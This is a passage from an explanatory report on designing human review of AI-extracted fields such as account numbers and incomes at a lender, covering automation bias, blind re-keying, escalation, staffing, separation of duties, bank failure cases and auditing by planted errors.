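Withholding the score recovered part of the lost accuracy, but clinicians still missed more treatments than they did without any AI. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians may have taken the missing score to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. A reviewer who reads "no confident value found" for an invoice's due date might likewise conclude that the invoice doesn't have one.

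The lender should therefore hide confidence scores at least until the reviewer has answered. If it hides an extracted value, it should hide the values in all fields of that type, so that an empty box doesn't hint at what the system found. When reviewers can see the extracted value, the reason for the flag should direct them to something on the page, with a question such as "Is this the monthly column?" rather than a label such as "low confidence".

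### Rare errors in a long queue

People tend to miss things they seldom see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner's paper "Rare items often missed in visual searches" describes this effect, and *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites it in a discussion of AI output in areas where errors have serious consequences. Errors were common in Beck and colleagues' experiment, where four of the seven tables that counted towards the results contained one. In the lender's queue, about one field in five is wrong, but only one in 100 high-scoring account numbers is. Reviewers may well catch a smaller share of those errors than the experiment suggests.

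Worledge and colleagues audited 92 court cases in which a debt collector had asked for a judgment. Six had defects so serious that the court should have rejected them, but it rejected none. Rarity can't fully explain this, because serious defects were about as rare in the experiment, at 11 in 204 reviews, yet students working without the assistant rejected 73% of those cases. The students had an explicit checklist and up to ten minutes per case, while court staff spend about four. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a clear task and enough time can partly offset the tendency to miss rare defects.

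Blind re-keying makes the rarity of errors less important, because the reviewer does the same work whether the extracted value is right or wrong and doesn't have to stay alert for an error that appears once in 100 fields.

The problem remains for fields that reviewers confirm by eye. With the medium-class threshold at 0.996, some of these fields are almost certainly correct. If the software sorted the queue by score, a reviewer could spend an hour on values that contain hardly any errors. Shuffling the queue avoids this. Seeded errors, which the lender plants to measure how many mistakes reviewers catch, also make errors slightly more frequent.

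If an invoice's three amounts don't add up, one reviewer should see all three on the same screen. Keeping a document's other flagged fields together saves reopening the page. It is less clear whether one reviewer should handle all the payslips from the same employer. After finding one misplaced column, a reviewer will spot the rest quickly, but a reviewer who misunderstands the layout will make the same mistake on every payslip. The lender could split each employer's payslips between two people and compare their correction rates.

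It is less clear whether the lender should start each shift with some obvious errors to make reviewers more alert. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research showing that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. But when Beck and colleagues made the first three values correct for some participants and wrong for others, the two groups showed no meaningful difference in how they handled the next seven.

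### What the reviewer has to enter

On many review screens, approving a value takes one click, while correcting it means typing a new one. Beck and colleagues tested the effect of this difference by requiring half of their participants to type the right value whenever they marked the AI's value as wrong, while the other half only had to mark it. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and let more errors through.

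They also rejected fewer correct values, so their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. That difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. Overall accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, but for the lender, an unnecessary query about an account number takes a few minutes of someone's time, while a missed error costs £3,000. Approval should therefore take as much effort as correction. Blind re-keying achieves this because the reviewer types a value either way.

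A box marked "I confirm this is accurate" is a poor way to get reviewers to check carefully. In *How choice architecture can promote and undermine tax compliance*, a similar confirmation helped only when the form overstated what people owed, which gave them their own reason to look closely. Beck and colleagues offered some participants a £0.75 bonus, on top of £1.95, for finishing in the most accurate 10%, but it made no meaningful difference.

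Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept a machine's answer, for example by having them give their own answer first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* discusses slow, deliberate thinking in its section on remedies for automation bias. Blind re-keying is a strong form of cognitive forcing. A milder form is to ask a question about the page before showing the extracted value, such as "Which period does this column cover?" for income. This question is meant to catch the misunderstood rules that Beck and colleagues' participants usually missed.

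If such a question adds five seconds to each of the lender's 48,000 monthly reviews, it increases the workload by 67 hours a month, or 25%. Reviewers will also learn to answer without looking if the answer is nearly always the same. The lender should use a question only where a field has a common error that the question would expose.

Even people who answer first can be swayed by seeing the machine's answer afterwards. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% cut-off. Switching corrected an error 29 times and introduced one 38 times.

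Something similar happens in data entry. *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* found that when people entered data twice, the remaining errors came from making the two sets of entries match each other, which sometimes added new mistakes. The paper suggests having someone else resolve the mismatches.

The lender should do the same. When a typed value differs from the extracted one, a second person should read the page; the software should not show the typist both values and ask which is right. This wouldn't take much work. If 100 of 10,000 account numbers were extracted wrongly, re-keying would reveal about 92 of the errors. Garza and colleagues put the average error rate for typing data once at 0.29%, which would add about 29 typing mistakes, so the second person would have about 120 cases to settle. In practice there would be fewer, because the software can test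 the check digits as soon as the reviewer finishes typing. The Dutch payments association, Betaalvereniging Nederland, writes in *Checking the beneficiary when making transfers* that these digits eliminate almost all typing errors.

### Time limits and deadlines

The lender's reviewers spend 20 seconds on each field, about the same pace as the court staff in Los Angeles, who have about four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements. A payslip is much easier to search than a 55-page case file, but an unusual payslip may still take several minutes to review.

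Managers have only weak evidence for treating time spent as proof of care. In *Full speed ahead*, Angosta, Ebmeyer and colleagues (2016) timed 154 students checking data and found a correlation of only 0.14 between time and accuracy, which was not statistically significant, although the least accurate students had spent very little time. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation, but after they adjusted for other factors, slower participants caught more errors and also rejected more correct values. Participants spent about 55 seconds on a screen whether the value was right or wrong.

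A minimum time per screen would therefore delay reviewers without making them check the values. Anyone who regularly approves values in two or three seconds is still worth investigating.

Time pressure can make errors larger without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave up a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one about 7% of the time, with or without time pressure, but their estimates were further from the truth under pressure. For the lender, the equivalent would be the same number of wrong incomes, but with larger errors.

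Commercial review tools tend to emphasise speed. Google Cloud advertises screen features that reduce handling time per document, along with efficiency statistics for each reviewer. The lender can use those statistics to plan staff numbers, but ranking reviewers by them would reward quick approvals.

Every review system also needs a rule for fields that nobody has checked by the deadline. In Worledge and colleagues' experiment, the software saved each student's answers after ten minutes and marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. In a payment system, the same rule would approve every account number that reviewers hadn't checked.

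Suppose the lender's daily payment run closes at 4 pm with some account numbers still waiting for review. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong and an error costs £3,000, releasing a payment unchecked loses £30 on average. The lender should hold the payment until the next day unless the delay would cost more than £30. A mortgage application should wait in the same way, because an automatic refusal at the deadline could do as much harm as an automatic approval.

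### When a second reviewer helps

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, and their mistakes are independent, only 4% of errors get past both. In practice, the gain is likely to be smaller. Garza and colleagues combined the results of studies published between 1978 and 2008 and found an average error rate of 0.29% when one person typed the data and 0.14% when two people did. If the typists' mistakes had been independent, almost no errors would have remained. Illegible originals, which mislead both people in the same way, may explain some of the remaining errors.

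Two reviewers can also share a misunderstanding. At the 31% catch rate that Beck and colleagues found for broken rules, two independent reviewers would both miss 48% of these errors, and two with the same training would probably miss more. A clearer instruction would help more than a second reviewer and cost less.

Checking data in pairs can leave more errors than checking it alone. Maxim and colleagues had a member of the research staff read the original aloud while the participant checked the screen. This left 4.7 times as many errors as double entry, and about twice as many as a participant checking alone by eye. The participants may have struggled to keep up, or relied too much on the reader.

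If a second reviewer can see that a colleague has approved a value, the approval is one more suggestion to accept it. The first reviewer may also check less carefully, knowing that someone else will look. Each reviewer should therefore answer without seeing the other's answer, and the software should compare the two.

Repeating checks at random is also inefficient. *Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact*, a study of research questionnaires, called a second check of data entry an avoidable cost. Rechecking 800 randomly chosen questionnaires revealed one wrong age, while an electronic filter for suspicious values found 11 errors in 416.

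Reviewing the whole queue a second time would cost the lender another £14,400 a month. If the second reviewers worked independently and caught 80% of the 2,016 surviving errors, each extra error caught would cost £8.93. If they relied on the first reviewers and caught only 40%, each would cost £17.86. Spending the same money on extending the queue by 48,000 fields would catch errors at £8.33 each. Second reviewers are more valuable where the lender already knows something is wrong, such as a mismatch after re-keying or a high-class field that is hard to read.

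### Better reviewers or better routing?

If reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the queue, the lender's residual error rate is 1.32%. The lender can reduce that rate by improving the reviews or by sending more of the errors to reviewers.

In general, if a share r of the errors reaches the queue and reviewers catch a share d of those, the number left is

14,400 × (1 − r × d)

| Errors that reach the queue (r) | Errors that reviewers catch (d) | Errors left | Residual error rate |
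|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 7,344 | 1.53% |
| 70% | 80% | 6,336 | 1.32% |
| 70% | 90% | 5,328 | 1.11% |
| 80% | 80% | 5,184 | 1.08% |
| 80% | 90% | 4,032 | 0.84% |
| 70% | 100% | 4,320 | 0.90% |
| 100% | 80% | 2,880 | 0.60% |

Because the formula multiplies the two shares, raising the lower one by a percentage point removes more errors than raising the higher one. At present, routing one more percentage point of errors to reviewers would remove 115 errors a month, while raising reviewer accuracy by one point would remove 101. Even perfect reviewers would leave a residual error rate of 0.90%, because 4,320 errors a month never reach them.

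The cost of each improvement matters more than this small difference. Re-keying the whole queue would raise the catch rate from 80% to about 92%, at a cost of about £5.50 per additional error caught. Extending the queue would cost £8.33 per additional error caught. On these figures, the lender should re-key the existing queue before extending it, at least for fields where an error costs more than £5.50. A better confidence score might be cheaper than either, since it could direct more errors to the queue without adding reviews.

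These totals leave out the errors that reviewers introduce. The queue also contains 37,920 correct values. If reviewers wrongly changed 1% of them, they would add 379 errors and raise the residual error rate to 1.40%.

The totals also count every error equally, although one payment to the wrong account costs as much as 1,500 misdirected routine letters. The lender should calculate a residual error rate for each consequence class, because a redesigned screen for account numbers may prevent most of the financial loss while hardly changing the totals.

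### A review screen for a payee account number

Suppose the timber merchant is a new supplier, so the lender has no confirmed account to match with the one on the invoice. The invoice shows two IBANs, one for the merchant and one for a finance company that collects its debts. The extracted number has a high score. The lender could specify the review screen like this:

1. **Document.** The whole invoice fills most of the screen, and the reviewer can enlarge any part of it. Software highlights everything that looks like an account number in the same colour.
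2. **Instruction.** The screen asks, "Which account does this invoice tell us to pay?" Below is one rule: if the invoice says that a finance company collects the debt, use that company's account.
3. **Account holder.** Before typing the number, the reviewer chooses "the supplier", "another company" or "can't tell". The last answer sends the invoice to a second person.
4. **Account number.** The reviewer types the IBAN into an empty box, which displays it in groups of four characters. The box doesn't allow pasting or suggest numbers. If the check digits fail, the software asks the reviewer to read the page again.
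5. **Other answers.** The reviewer can also choose "no account number", "unreadable" or "something looks wrong". Each requires a short typed reason, so that it is no easier than entering the number.
6. **Hidden information.** The reviewer can't see the extracted number, its score, the reason for the review or anyone else's answer.
7. **Comparison.** If the typed and extracted numbers match, the software accepts the number. If they differ, a second person gets the same empty screen. If the two people agree, the lender uses their number. Otherwise it asks the merchant.
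8. **Time.** There is no countdown. If nobody has finished the review when the payment run closes, the payment waits and the invoice moves to the front of the next day's queue.
9. **Record.** The software saves the page image, every entry, who made it and when.
10. **First payment.** Before paying a new account for the first time, someone calls the merchant on a number that didn't come from the invoice, since re-keying can't reveal a forged IBAN.

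## Choosing who reviews

The review screen for account numbers passes an invoice to a second person when the first can't tell whose account it shows. That helps only if the second person knows more than the first or can see more evidence. The choice of second reviewer should therefore depend on what is uncertain.

Suppose a mortgage applicant photographs a payslip with a fold through the gross pay, which could be £5,100 or £5,700. A trained clerk can settle this by enlarging the image and adding the deductions to the net pay. The gross pay turns out to be £5,700, including £600 of overtime. An underwriter, who judges whether applications meet the lending policy, has to decide whether the overtime counts as income. The underwriter then notices that the applicant's bank statement shows a smaller salary payment than the payslip does, so a fraud specialist needs to check whether the payslip is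 genuine.

If the clerk had left out the overtime to be careful, they would have been making lending policy without anyone noticing. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) describes a similar shift with software. A bank buys a tool to copy figures out of financial statements, the tool starts drafting credit memos, and nobody updates the credit policy. The article argues that a credit file should show that someone who understood the borrower made the decision, which a clerk's tick beside an income figure doesn't do.

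### What each reviewer needs

| | Document clerk | Underwriter | Fraud specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What does the page say? | Does this figure count under the lending policy? | Is the document genuine? |
| Knowledge | Common layouts, date formats and misreadings | Lending policy and types of pay | Signs of editing and known frauds |
| Access | The whole page, enlarged if necessary | The whole application, including bank statements | The original file, similar documents and outside contacts |
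| Typical time | 30 seconds a field | 5 minutes a case | 30 minutes a case |
| Power | Enter a value or hold the document | Change the income that the lender uses, or pause the application | Freeze the application or payment |

The times are planning assumptions, and the lender should replace them with its own measurements.

Reviewers need the power to act on their doubts, which is easy to overlook when choosing them. In the U.S. Bank case, FinCEN said that appointing a compliance officer was not enough if the officer lacked the authority, resources or time to do the job. The OCC, which supervises US national banks, takes a similar view of people who review AI output, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. A clerk who sees something odd on an invoice should therefore be able to hold the payment without asking a manager.

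### An escalation path

Each step needs one named person in charge, with a named deputy for absences. A shared inbox is a poor substitute, because everyone who uses it can assume someone else has dealt with the case.

1. **First reading.** The clerk who opens the document owns it. If the clerk can't settle a value within two minutes, it goes to step 2.
2. **Second reading.** The review team's leader has another clerk read the page without seeing the first answer. If they disagree or can't read it, the leader asks the customer for a better copy.
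3. **Meaning.** The underwriter assigned to the application decides whether a correctly read figure is the one the policy requires.
4. **Authenticity.** The fraud specialist on duty takes any document that looks altered. Clerks and underwriters can send one here directly, and they shouldn't question the customer first, since that could warn a fraudster.
5. **Unclear rules.** If the policy doesn't settle the case, the head of credit risk decides and rewrites the instruction, so that the next clerk doesn't face the same problem.

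If a case isn't settled within a step's time limit, it moves up to the next owner, and the loan or payment stays on hold. The owner who settles the case should also tell the clerk the answer, or the clerk will keep sending up the same question.

Reviewers also need a way to raise concerns without going through their managers. In 2013, U.S. Bank employees prepared a presentation for the chief executive that listed the alert caps among the weaknesses in the bank's anti-money-laundering controls. FinCEN reports that the chief compliance officer removed the references to the caps and added positive information. The same officer had earlier rebuked a colleague for using email to raise concerns about another gap. At the lender, any reviewer should be able to take a concern straight to internal audit.

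### How many people the queue needs

The lender's queue receives 48,000 fields a month. Confirming a value by eye takes about 20 seconds and re-keying it about 29, so 30 seconds a field is a sensible allowance if clerks re-key most of the queue. That comes to 400 hours a month. After holidays, training and breaks, a full-time employee might have 150 productive hours a month, so the lender needs 2.7 full-time clerks.

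With three clerks, the team would have 450 hours available, 50 more than it needs. If one clerk took a two-week holiday, the team would be 25 hours short.

Now suppose the lender keeps the 400 hours fixed while the number of flagged fields grows.

| Flagged fields a month | Hours needed at 30 seconds | Clerks needed | Seconds per field with 400 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 | 400 | 2.7 | 30 |
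| 60,000 | 500 | 3.3 | 24 |
| 72,000 | 600 | 4.0 | 20 |
| 96,000 | 800 | 5.3 | 15 |

When the number of fields doubles, each one gets 15 seconds, which is too little even to confirm a value by eye. The clerks can rush, or they can keep to 30 seconds and leave 48,000 fields unreviewed every month. Rushing is more dangerous because it is harder to notice. Every field would still have a reviewer's name beside it, whereas a backlog would show up in a daily count. But a visible backlog isn't safe either, as Legal 500 warns that managers can come to treat significant warnings as background noise when review capacity doesn't grow with volume.

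In 2009, the officer in charge of U.S. Bank's anti-money-laundering controls warned the bank of a projected 47% increase in alerts and described the staff as "stretched dangerously thin". The same percentage increase at the lender would cut the time reviewers have for each field to about 20 seconds.

Clerks account for only part of the review time. If 5% of the queue goes to underwriters at five minutes a case, that adds 200 hours. If another 0.5% goes to fraud specialists at half an hour each, that adds 120. The total is then 720 hours, or 4.8 people, with 44% of the time spent on 5.5% of the fields. If a lender plans only for clerks, its underwriters will probably answer these questions in a hurry between other tasks.

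### Separation of duties

Separation of duties means dividing a process so that no one person can both make a mistake, or commit a fraud, and hide it. For extracted data, the division might look like this:

| Duty | Who does it | Who must not do it |
|---|---|---|
| Set consequence classes and thresholds | The risk team | The manager responsible for clearing the queue |
| Review values | Clerks, underwriters and fraud specialists | Anyone who earns commission on the loan |
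| Change a supplier's stored account number | The supplier records team | Anyone who reviews or pays that supplier's invoices |
| Release a payment | The payments team | The person who entered or reviewed the account number |
| Audit the process | Internal audit or an outside firm | Anyone who performs the other duties |

A clerk who could both enter an account number and release the payment could send the money to a friend. Someone who could change the stored number could do this even more easily, because an invoice that matches a confirmed account moves down a class and may get no review.

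A small lender may not have enough staff for five separate teams. It could let the risk team handle supplier records, for example. But it should never let the same person review an account number and release the payment, or set a threshold and certify that it works.

U.S. Bank broke the second of those rules. Its regulator told it in 2010 that the person who had validated its monitoring software was not independent. FinCEN found that the software's manager then wrote the validation reports and asked a colleague to read and sign them. Both people signed each report, but only the manager had examined the software. The manager assured the colleague that signing did not amount to validating anything. The manager also explained that an outside review would cost tens of thousands of dollars, and told the colleague "you are sufficient" until someone forced the bank to pay for one.

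### Three approvers at Citibank

In August 2020, three people approved a Citibank transaction that mistakenly sent out about $894 million. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022) sets out what happened. Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August, Revlon wanted to pay the lenders some interest. The easiest way to do this in Citibank's software was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan and direct the principal, the sum still owed, to an internal account. Unless someone overrode the default setting, the software would send the principal to the lenders as well.

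Citibank used a "six-eye" procedure for such transactions. A maker entered the details, a checker verified them and an approver gave final consent. The maker and checker worked for Wipro, an outsourcing company based in India, and the approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. Keeping the principal inside the bank required changing three settings. The maker changed one, and all three people believed this was enough.

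Citibank sent the money at around 6 pm, about an hour after the team got the instruction to proceed. It discovered the mistake the next day and asked for the principal back. Some lenders refused to return about $500 million, and a trial court ruled that they could keep it. An appeals court overturned that ruling in September 2022, more than two years after the payment.

The three approvals gave little protection because all three people held the same wrong belief. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have made the same mistake.

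A different kind of evidence, a list of outgoing payments, could have exposed the error. The instruction was to keep the principal in the bank, so a total of about $900 million would have looked wrong to anyone expecting only interest. In April 2024, Citi credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280, though no money left the bank. According to Fortune (2025), a payments employee and a second employee assigned to check the transaction both missed the error. A third noticed a problem with the bank's account balances 90 minutes after the payment posted.

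At the lender, whoever releases a payment run should therefore check something the reviewers didn't see, such as a list of amounts and payees beside each supplier's usual payments. Checking the same invoice again would add much less.

Sequential approval can also make later approvers less thorough. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, had people search images for rare targets. Individuals found about 40% of them. Pairs found 71% when neither saw the other's answers, slightly more than two independent searchers should find. In another experiment, second searchers who saw marks supposedly made by a reliable partner spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for those who went first. They didn't find significantly fewer of the targets that the partner had missed, though there were only nine of those. These pairs still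 did better than individuals, so a second reviewer helps even after seeing the first answer.

Other parts of the Citibank case don't carry over to document review. Nobody misread a document, and everyone understood the instruction. Blind re-keying would not have helped, because a second maker with the same belief would have chosen the same settings. Re-keying works better for account numbers because the right answer is printed on the page and two people rarely mistype it in the same way. The closest equivalent at the lender is a misunderstood rule, such as what counts as gross income. The case is also a single failure, so we can't tell from it how many mistakes the six-eye procedure had already stopped.

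### Outsourced reviewers and staff paid by volume

Two of the three people in the Citibank case worked for a contractor, but the bank's own manager made the same mistake, so outsourcing alone doesn't explain it. The US foreclosure scandal is better evidence of what can go wrong. After the housing crash, mortgage companies had to file sworn statements (affidavits) of what borrowers owed before repossessing many homes. The Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS's *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011) examined 14 companies that handled more than two-thirds of US mortgages. The people who signed these affidavits often had not checked the documents themselves, and some worked for outside firms.

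Many of the companies supervised the law firms they hired, but often checked only things like speed, responsiveness and insurance, not whether the documents were accurate. Examiners found no evidence that any company had audited the contractors that signed documents on its behalf. Some companies had no written contract with their law firms, and some relied on those firms to keep the files, so it was hard to reconstruct what anyone had reviewed.

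At some companies, the sworn amounts differed from the companies' own records, typically by less than $500. Nearly half of those differences disadvantaged the borrower. The borrowers in the sampled files were seriously behind on their loans, and only a small number of the foreclosures should not have gone ahead. The sample was too small to estimate how common such cases were across the industry.

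A lender that outsources reviews should put these terms in the contract:

- Reviewers see the whole source document and can hold a payment or application themselves.
- They can escalate directly to the lender's underwriters and fraud specialists, without going through the contractor's manager.
- The lender keeps the page images and every entry.
- The lender can test and audit the work at any time, using the same tests it gives its own staff.
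- The contractor can't pass the work to another firm or to an AI model without permission.

The last term matters more now that a contractor paid per field could use a model to do the work much more cheaply.

Paying by volume causes problems with in-house staff too. Suppose clerks earn 8p for each value they confirm by eye. A clerk who spends 20 seconds on each value earns £14.40 an hour, and one who spends 10 seconds earns £28.80. Suppose also that 21% of the values in the queue are wrong, and that the faster pace raises the share of errors missed from 20% to 40%. The faster clerk then lets through about 15 more errors an hour than if the same values were checked at the slower pace. At £30 an error, the lender loses about £450 for that hour, while the clerk earns an extra £14.40.

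Blind re-keying limits the damage from careless entries, because they usually won't match the extracted value and will go to a second person. Paying for each correction would reward clerks for changing correct values. An hourly wage avoids both problems.

Even reviewers paid by the hour will feel pressure if their manager has a processing target. The foreclosure examiners found an "undue emphasis on quantitative production and timelines", along with too few staff and too little training. Because these problems occurred together, the review can't show how much harm the targets alone caused.

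One workable arrangement is to keep reviewers in the processing department but take certain decisions away from their manager. The manager can plan shifts and ask for more staff, but someone else sets the thresholds and the minimum time allowance. The manager's own appraisal counts errors that got through as well as documents processed. Moving reviewers out of the department to report to the risk team would also protect them, but it would separate them from the people who know why a supplier has changed its invoices.

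### Keeping reviewers skilled

As extraction improves, clerks see fewer ordinary documents and mostly review ones that are blurred, unusual or contradictory. An experienced clerk recognises a strange payslip by comparing it with thousands of normal ones, which someone hired after the automation has not seen. The problem may take years to appear, because experienced staff compensate for it until they leave.

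The lender already needs people to re-key random samples of auto-accepted fields to test its confidence scores. If every clerk takes a turn, this testing also gives them practice on ordinary documents, which make up most of the samples. Underwriters could get similar practice by assessing a few applications a month from the original documents, without the extracted figures.

Even with practice, the lender wouldn't have enough people to replace the software. If the extraction model failed for a month, entering all 480,000 fields by hand would take 4,000 hours, a month's work for about 27 people. Three clerks could do about 11% of it. The lender should therefore decide in advance which documents to process first and which applications and payments would wait.

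### A second AI model as the reviewer

A model could check values much more cheaply than a clerk. It could also look at all 432,000 auto-accepted fields, which contain 4,320 errors that no reviewer sees. Suppose it flags a third of those errors and also wrongly flags 1% of the correct values. The queue grows by about 5,700 fields, which cost £1,715 to review at £0.30 each. If people catch 80% of the errors among them, the lender removes another 1,152 errors at £1.49 each. Extending the queue by lowering the bar for review would cost £8.33 an error. (If the confidence score already includes agreement with a second model, the lender has had much of this benefit.)

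There is also a reasonable argument for calling review by a model oversight. A model doesn't get tired or have a processing target. If the purpose of review is to find errors, it seems odd to count a clerk who approves everything in two seconds as oversight, but not a model that finds a third of the mistakes.

But that argument is mainly a reason to stop counting the clerk as a reviewer. A model has other weaknesses. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that two models often make the same mistake, and one misleading line in a document might fool both. The reviewing model also isn't independent of the people it is supposed to check, because the team that chose the extraction model would probably choose the reviewer too, write its instructions and decide when to ignore it. The lender can't hold the model responsible for failing to stop a payment, even if it gives the model the power to do so.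 And a model can't meet a legal requirement for human intervention, which the EU's money-laundering rules will impose from July 2027.

The lender should count a second model as an automated check, like a check digit, and use it to decide which fields people review. Using the model shouldn't reduce the number of human reviews that the law or the consequence class requires.

It also matters when people see the model's answer. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students inspected circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone, and others checked boards that a robot had supposedly inspected first. The robot marked about 95% of the defects correctly but missed five near the end. Students working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, while students working after the robot found 3.3. Both groups searched almost all of each board, so the second group seems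 to have paid less attention to what they were looking at.

If the catch rate of the lender's clerks fell by the same proportion, they would find 63% of the errors the model missed, instead of 80%. The model would have to catch about 46% of the errors in the queue to make up for the clerks' lost attention. A less reliable model might not make people relax as much, but the lender can avoid the risk by hiding the model's verdict until the clerk has entered a value.

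## Measuring whether the review works

The lender based its plans on the assumptions that 1% of its auto-accepted fields are wrong and that reviewers catch 80% of the errors in the queue. It can't confirm either figure with its queue software. In a typical month the software would report 48,000 reviews and 8,064 corrections. It would not report the 2,016 errors that reviewers approved, because the log records an approved error the same way as an approved correct value. Nor would it report the 4,320 errors among auto-accepted fields, because those fields never entered the queue.

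Queue statistics can even improve as results get worse. *Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on checking language models' answers, gives a formula for the error rate among unreviewed items. It multiplies the overall error rate by the share of errors that escape review, then divides by the share of all items that escape review. For the lender, that is 3% × 0.3 ÷ 0.9, or 1%. If the confidence score deteriorated so that half the errors escaped instead of 30%, the rate would rise to 1.7%. Reviewers would see fewer errors, so their correction rate would fall from 16.8% to 12%, which a manager could easily mistake for better extraction.

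### Auditing the fields nobody reviewed

Each month the lender can draw 1,500 auto-accepted fields at random and have staff re-key them blind. If the true error rate is 1%, the sample will contain about 15 errors. The 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 1,500), or about 0.5 percentage points, so the lender would know that roughly 0.5% to 1.5% of all auto-accepted fields are wrong. That is still a wide range, from 2,160 to 6,480 errors a month. Halving the margin takes four times as many fields, which at 30 seconds each would raise the re-keying time from 12.5 to 50 hours a month.

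The people who re-key the sample also make mistakes. These people would mistype about four of the 1,500 values at the average error rate that Garza and colleagues found for data typed once. The lender would then measure an error rate of about 1.3%, unless someone else resolved each mismatch by reading the page.

The sample has to include fields that the software left blank. *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write up medical consultations, cites an audit in which omissions made up 54% of one product's errors and 83% of another's. Omissions are also hard to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems look for them. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. An auditor checking a blank field therefore needs to search the whole page.

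*One note in three* points out that audit results also depend on how strict the auditors are. The lender should write down whether "J. Smith" for "John Smith" counts as an error and keep to that rule. Otherwise the effect of a new auditor could be mistaken for a change in the software.

Staff should also investigate fields that look suspicious, but those results don't belong in the estimate. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recommends choosing some audits at random so that trends are meaningful.

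### Checking more where errors cost more

A simple random sample consists mostly of fields where an error would do little harm. The lender can check more of the fields where an error would do serious harm, and then correct for the imbalance. These include the account numbers and incomes that moved down a class after an independent match, since an error in one of them would still do just as much harm.

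With invented results, the audit might look like this:

| Auto-accepted fields | Number | Sampled | Errors found | Error rate | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched account numbers and incomes | 60,000 | 700 | 1 | 0.14% | 86 |
| Other medium-class fields | 132,000 | 500 | 1 | 0.20% | 264 |
| Low-class fields | 240,000 | 300 | 5 | 1.67% | 4,000 |
| Total | 432,000 | 1,500 | 7 | | 4,350 |

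Multiplying each group's error rate by its size gives 4,350 errors, or 1.0% of all fields. The raw sample rate, seven errors in 1,500 fields, is only 0.5% because the sample contains few of the low-class fields where most of the errors are. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) makes the same kind of correction. A quarter of its sample came from images in which airport staff had missed a threat, although staff had missed only about one in eight, so the study reweighted the results.

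With only 300 low-class fields, the overall figure has a margin of error of about 0.8 points instead of 0.5, but the lender learns much more about the first row. The single error there deserves an investigation, because if matching lets through one wrong account number in 10,000, as the lender assumed, 700 matched numbers would have only a 7% chance of containing one.

### Planting errors in the queue

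The lender can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by planting known errors in the queue. If it plants 200 and reviewers catch 160, the catch rate is 80%, give or take 5.5 points. At that rate, the 8,064 real errors they corrected would be part of a total of 10,080 (8,064 ÷ 0.8), so they would have missed 2,016. With the margin, the number missed would be between about 1,370 and 2,760.

When reviewers confirm extracted values by eye, a seeded test item pairs a wrong value with a genuine page. When they re-key values without seeing the extracted ones, a wrong extracted value wouldn't test them, so the item is a page that is easy to get wrong, such as an invoice with two IBANs. The lender already knows the correct value for that page.

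Some planted fields should contain correct values, to show how often reviewers object to them. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings. At that 10% rate, the lender's reviewers would query about 3,800 correct values a month.

Airports use seeding on a much larger scale. Their X-ray systems insert stored images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of passengers' bags and record whether the security screener spots them. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million of these events, involving 728 screeners at a European airport over four years, and compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners who spotted more fake threats also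 did better in the covert tests, so performance on seeds is some guide to performance on real items. But screeners found only 79% of the covert items, a smaller share than they found of the fake threats. The lender should likewise expect its reviewers to do somewhat worse on real errors than on seeds.

Seeding is better at measuring a team than an individual. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 seeds per airport screener were enough for a first indication of who was performing well. Decisions with consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining, needed 214 on average. Each of the lender's three clerks would see about 67 seeds a month, which gives a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 percentage points. Reaching 214 would take more than three months. The airport figures may not transfer exactly, because the number of seeds needed depends on how much staff differ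 in ability.

Testing reviewers in a training room would probably overstate their accuracy, though it would be easier to organise than planting test cases in live work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, they missed 12%. The setting had changed as well as the frequency of cancer, but a laboratory experiment that varied only the frequency showed the same pattern. Participants missed 7% of targets that appeared half the time and 30% of those that appeared 1% of the time, according to *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

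Seeding makes errors more frequent. At the airport, 2.9% of bags contained a fake threat. Only 1% of the lender's high-scoring account numbers are really wrong, so seeding them at the airport's rate would make errors nearly four times as common. Reviewers might well catch a larger share of them as a result. That would help while the seeding continued, but the lender couldn't assume the same catch rate in a queue without seeds.

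### Two objections to seeding

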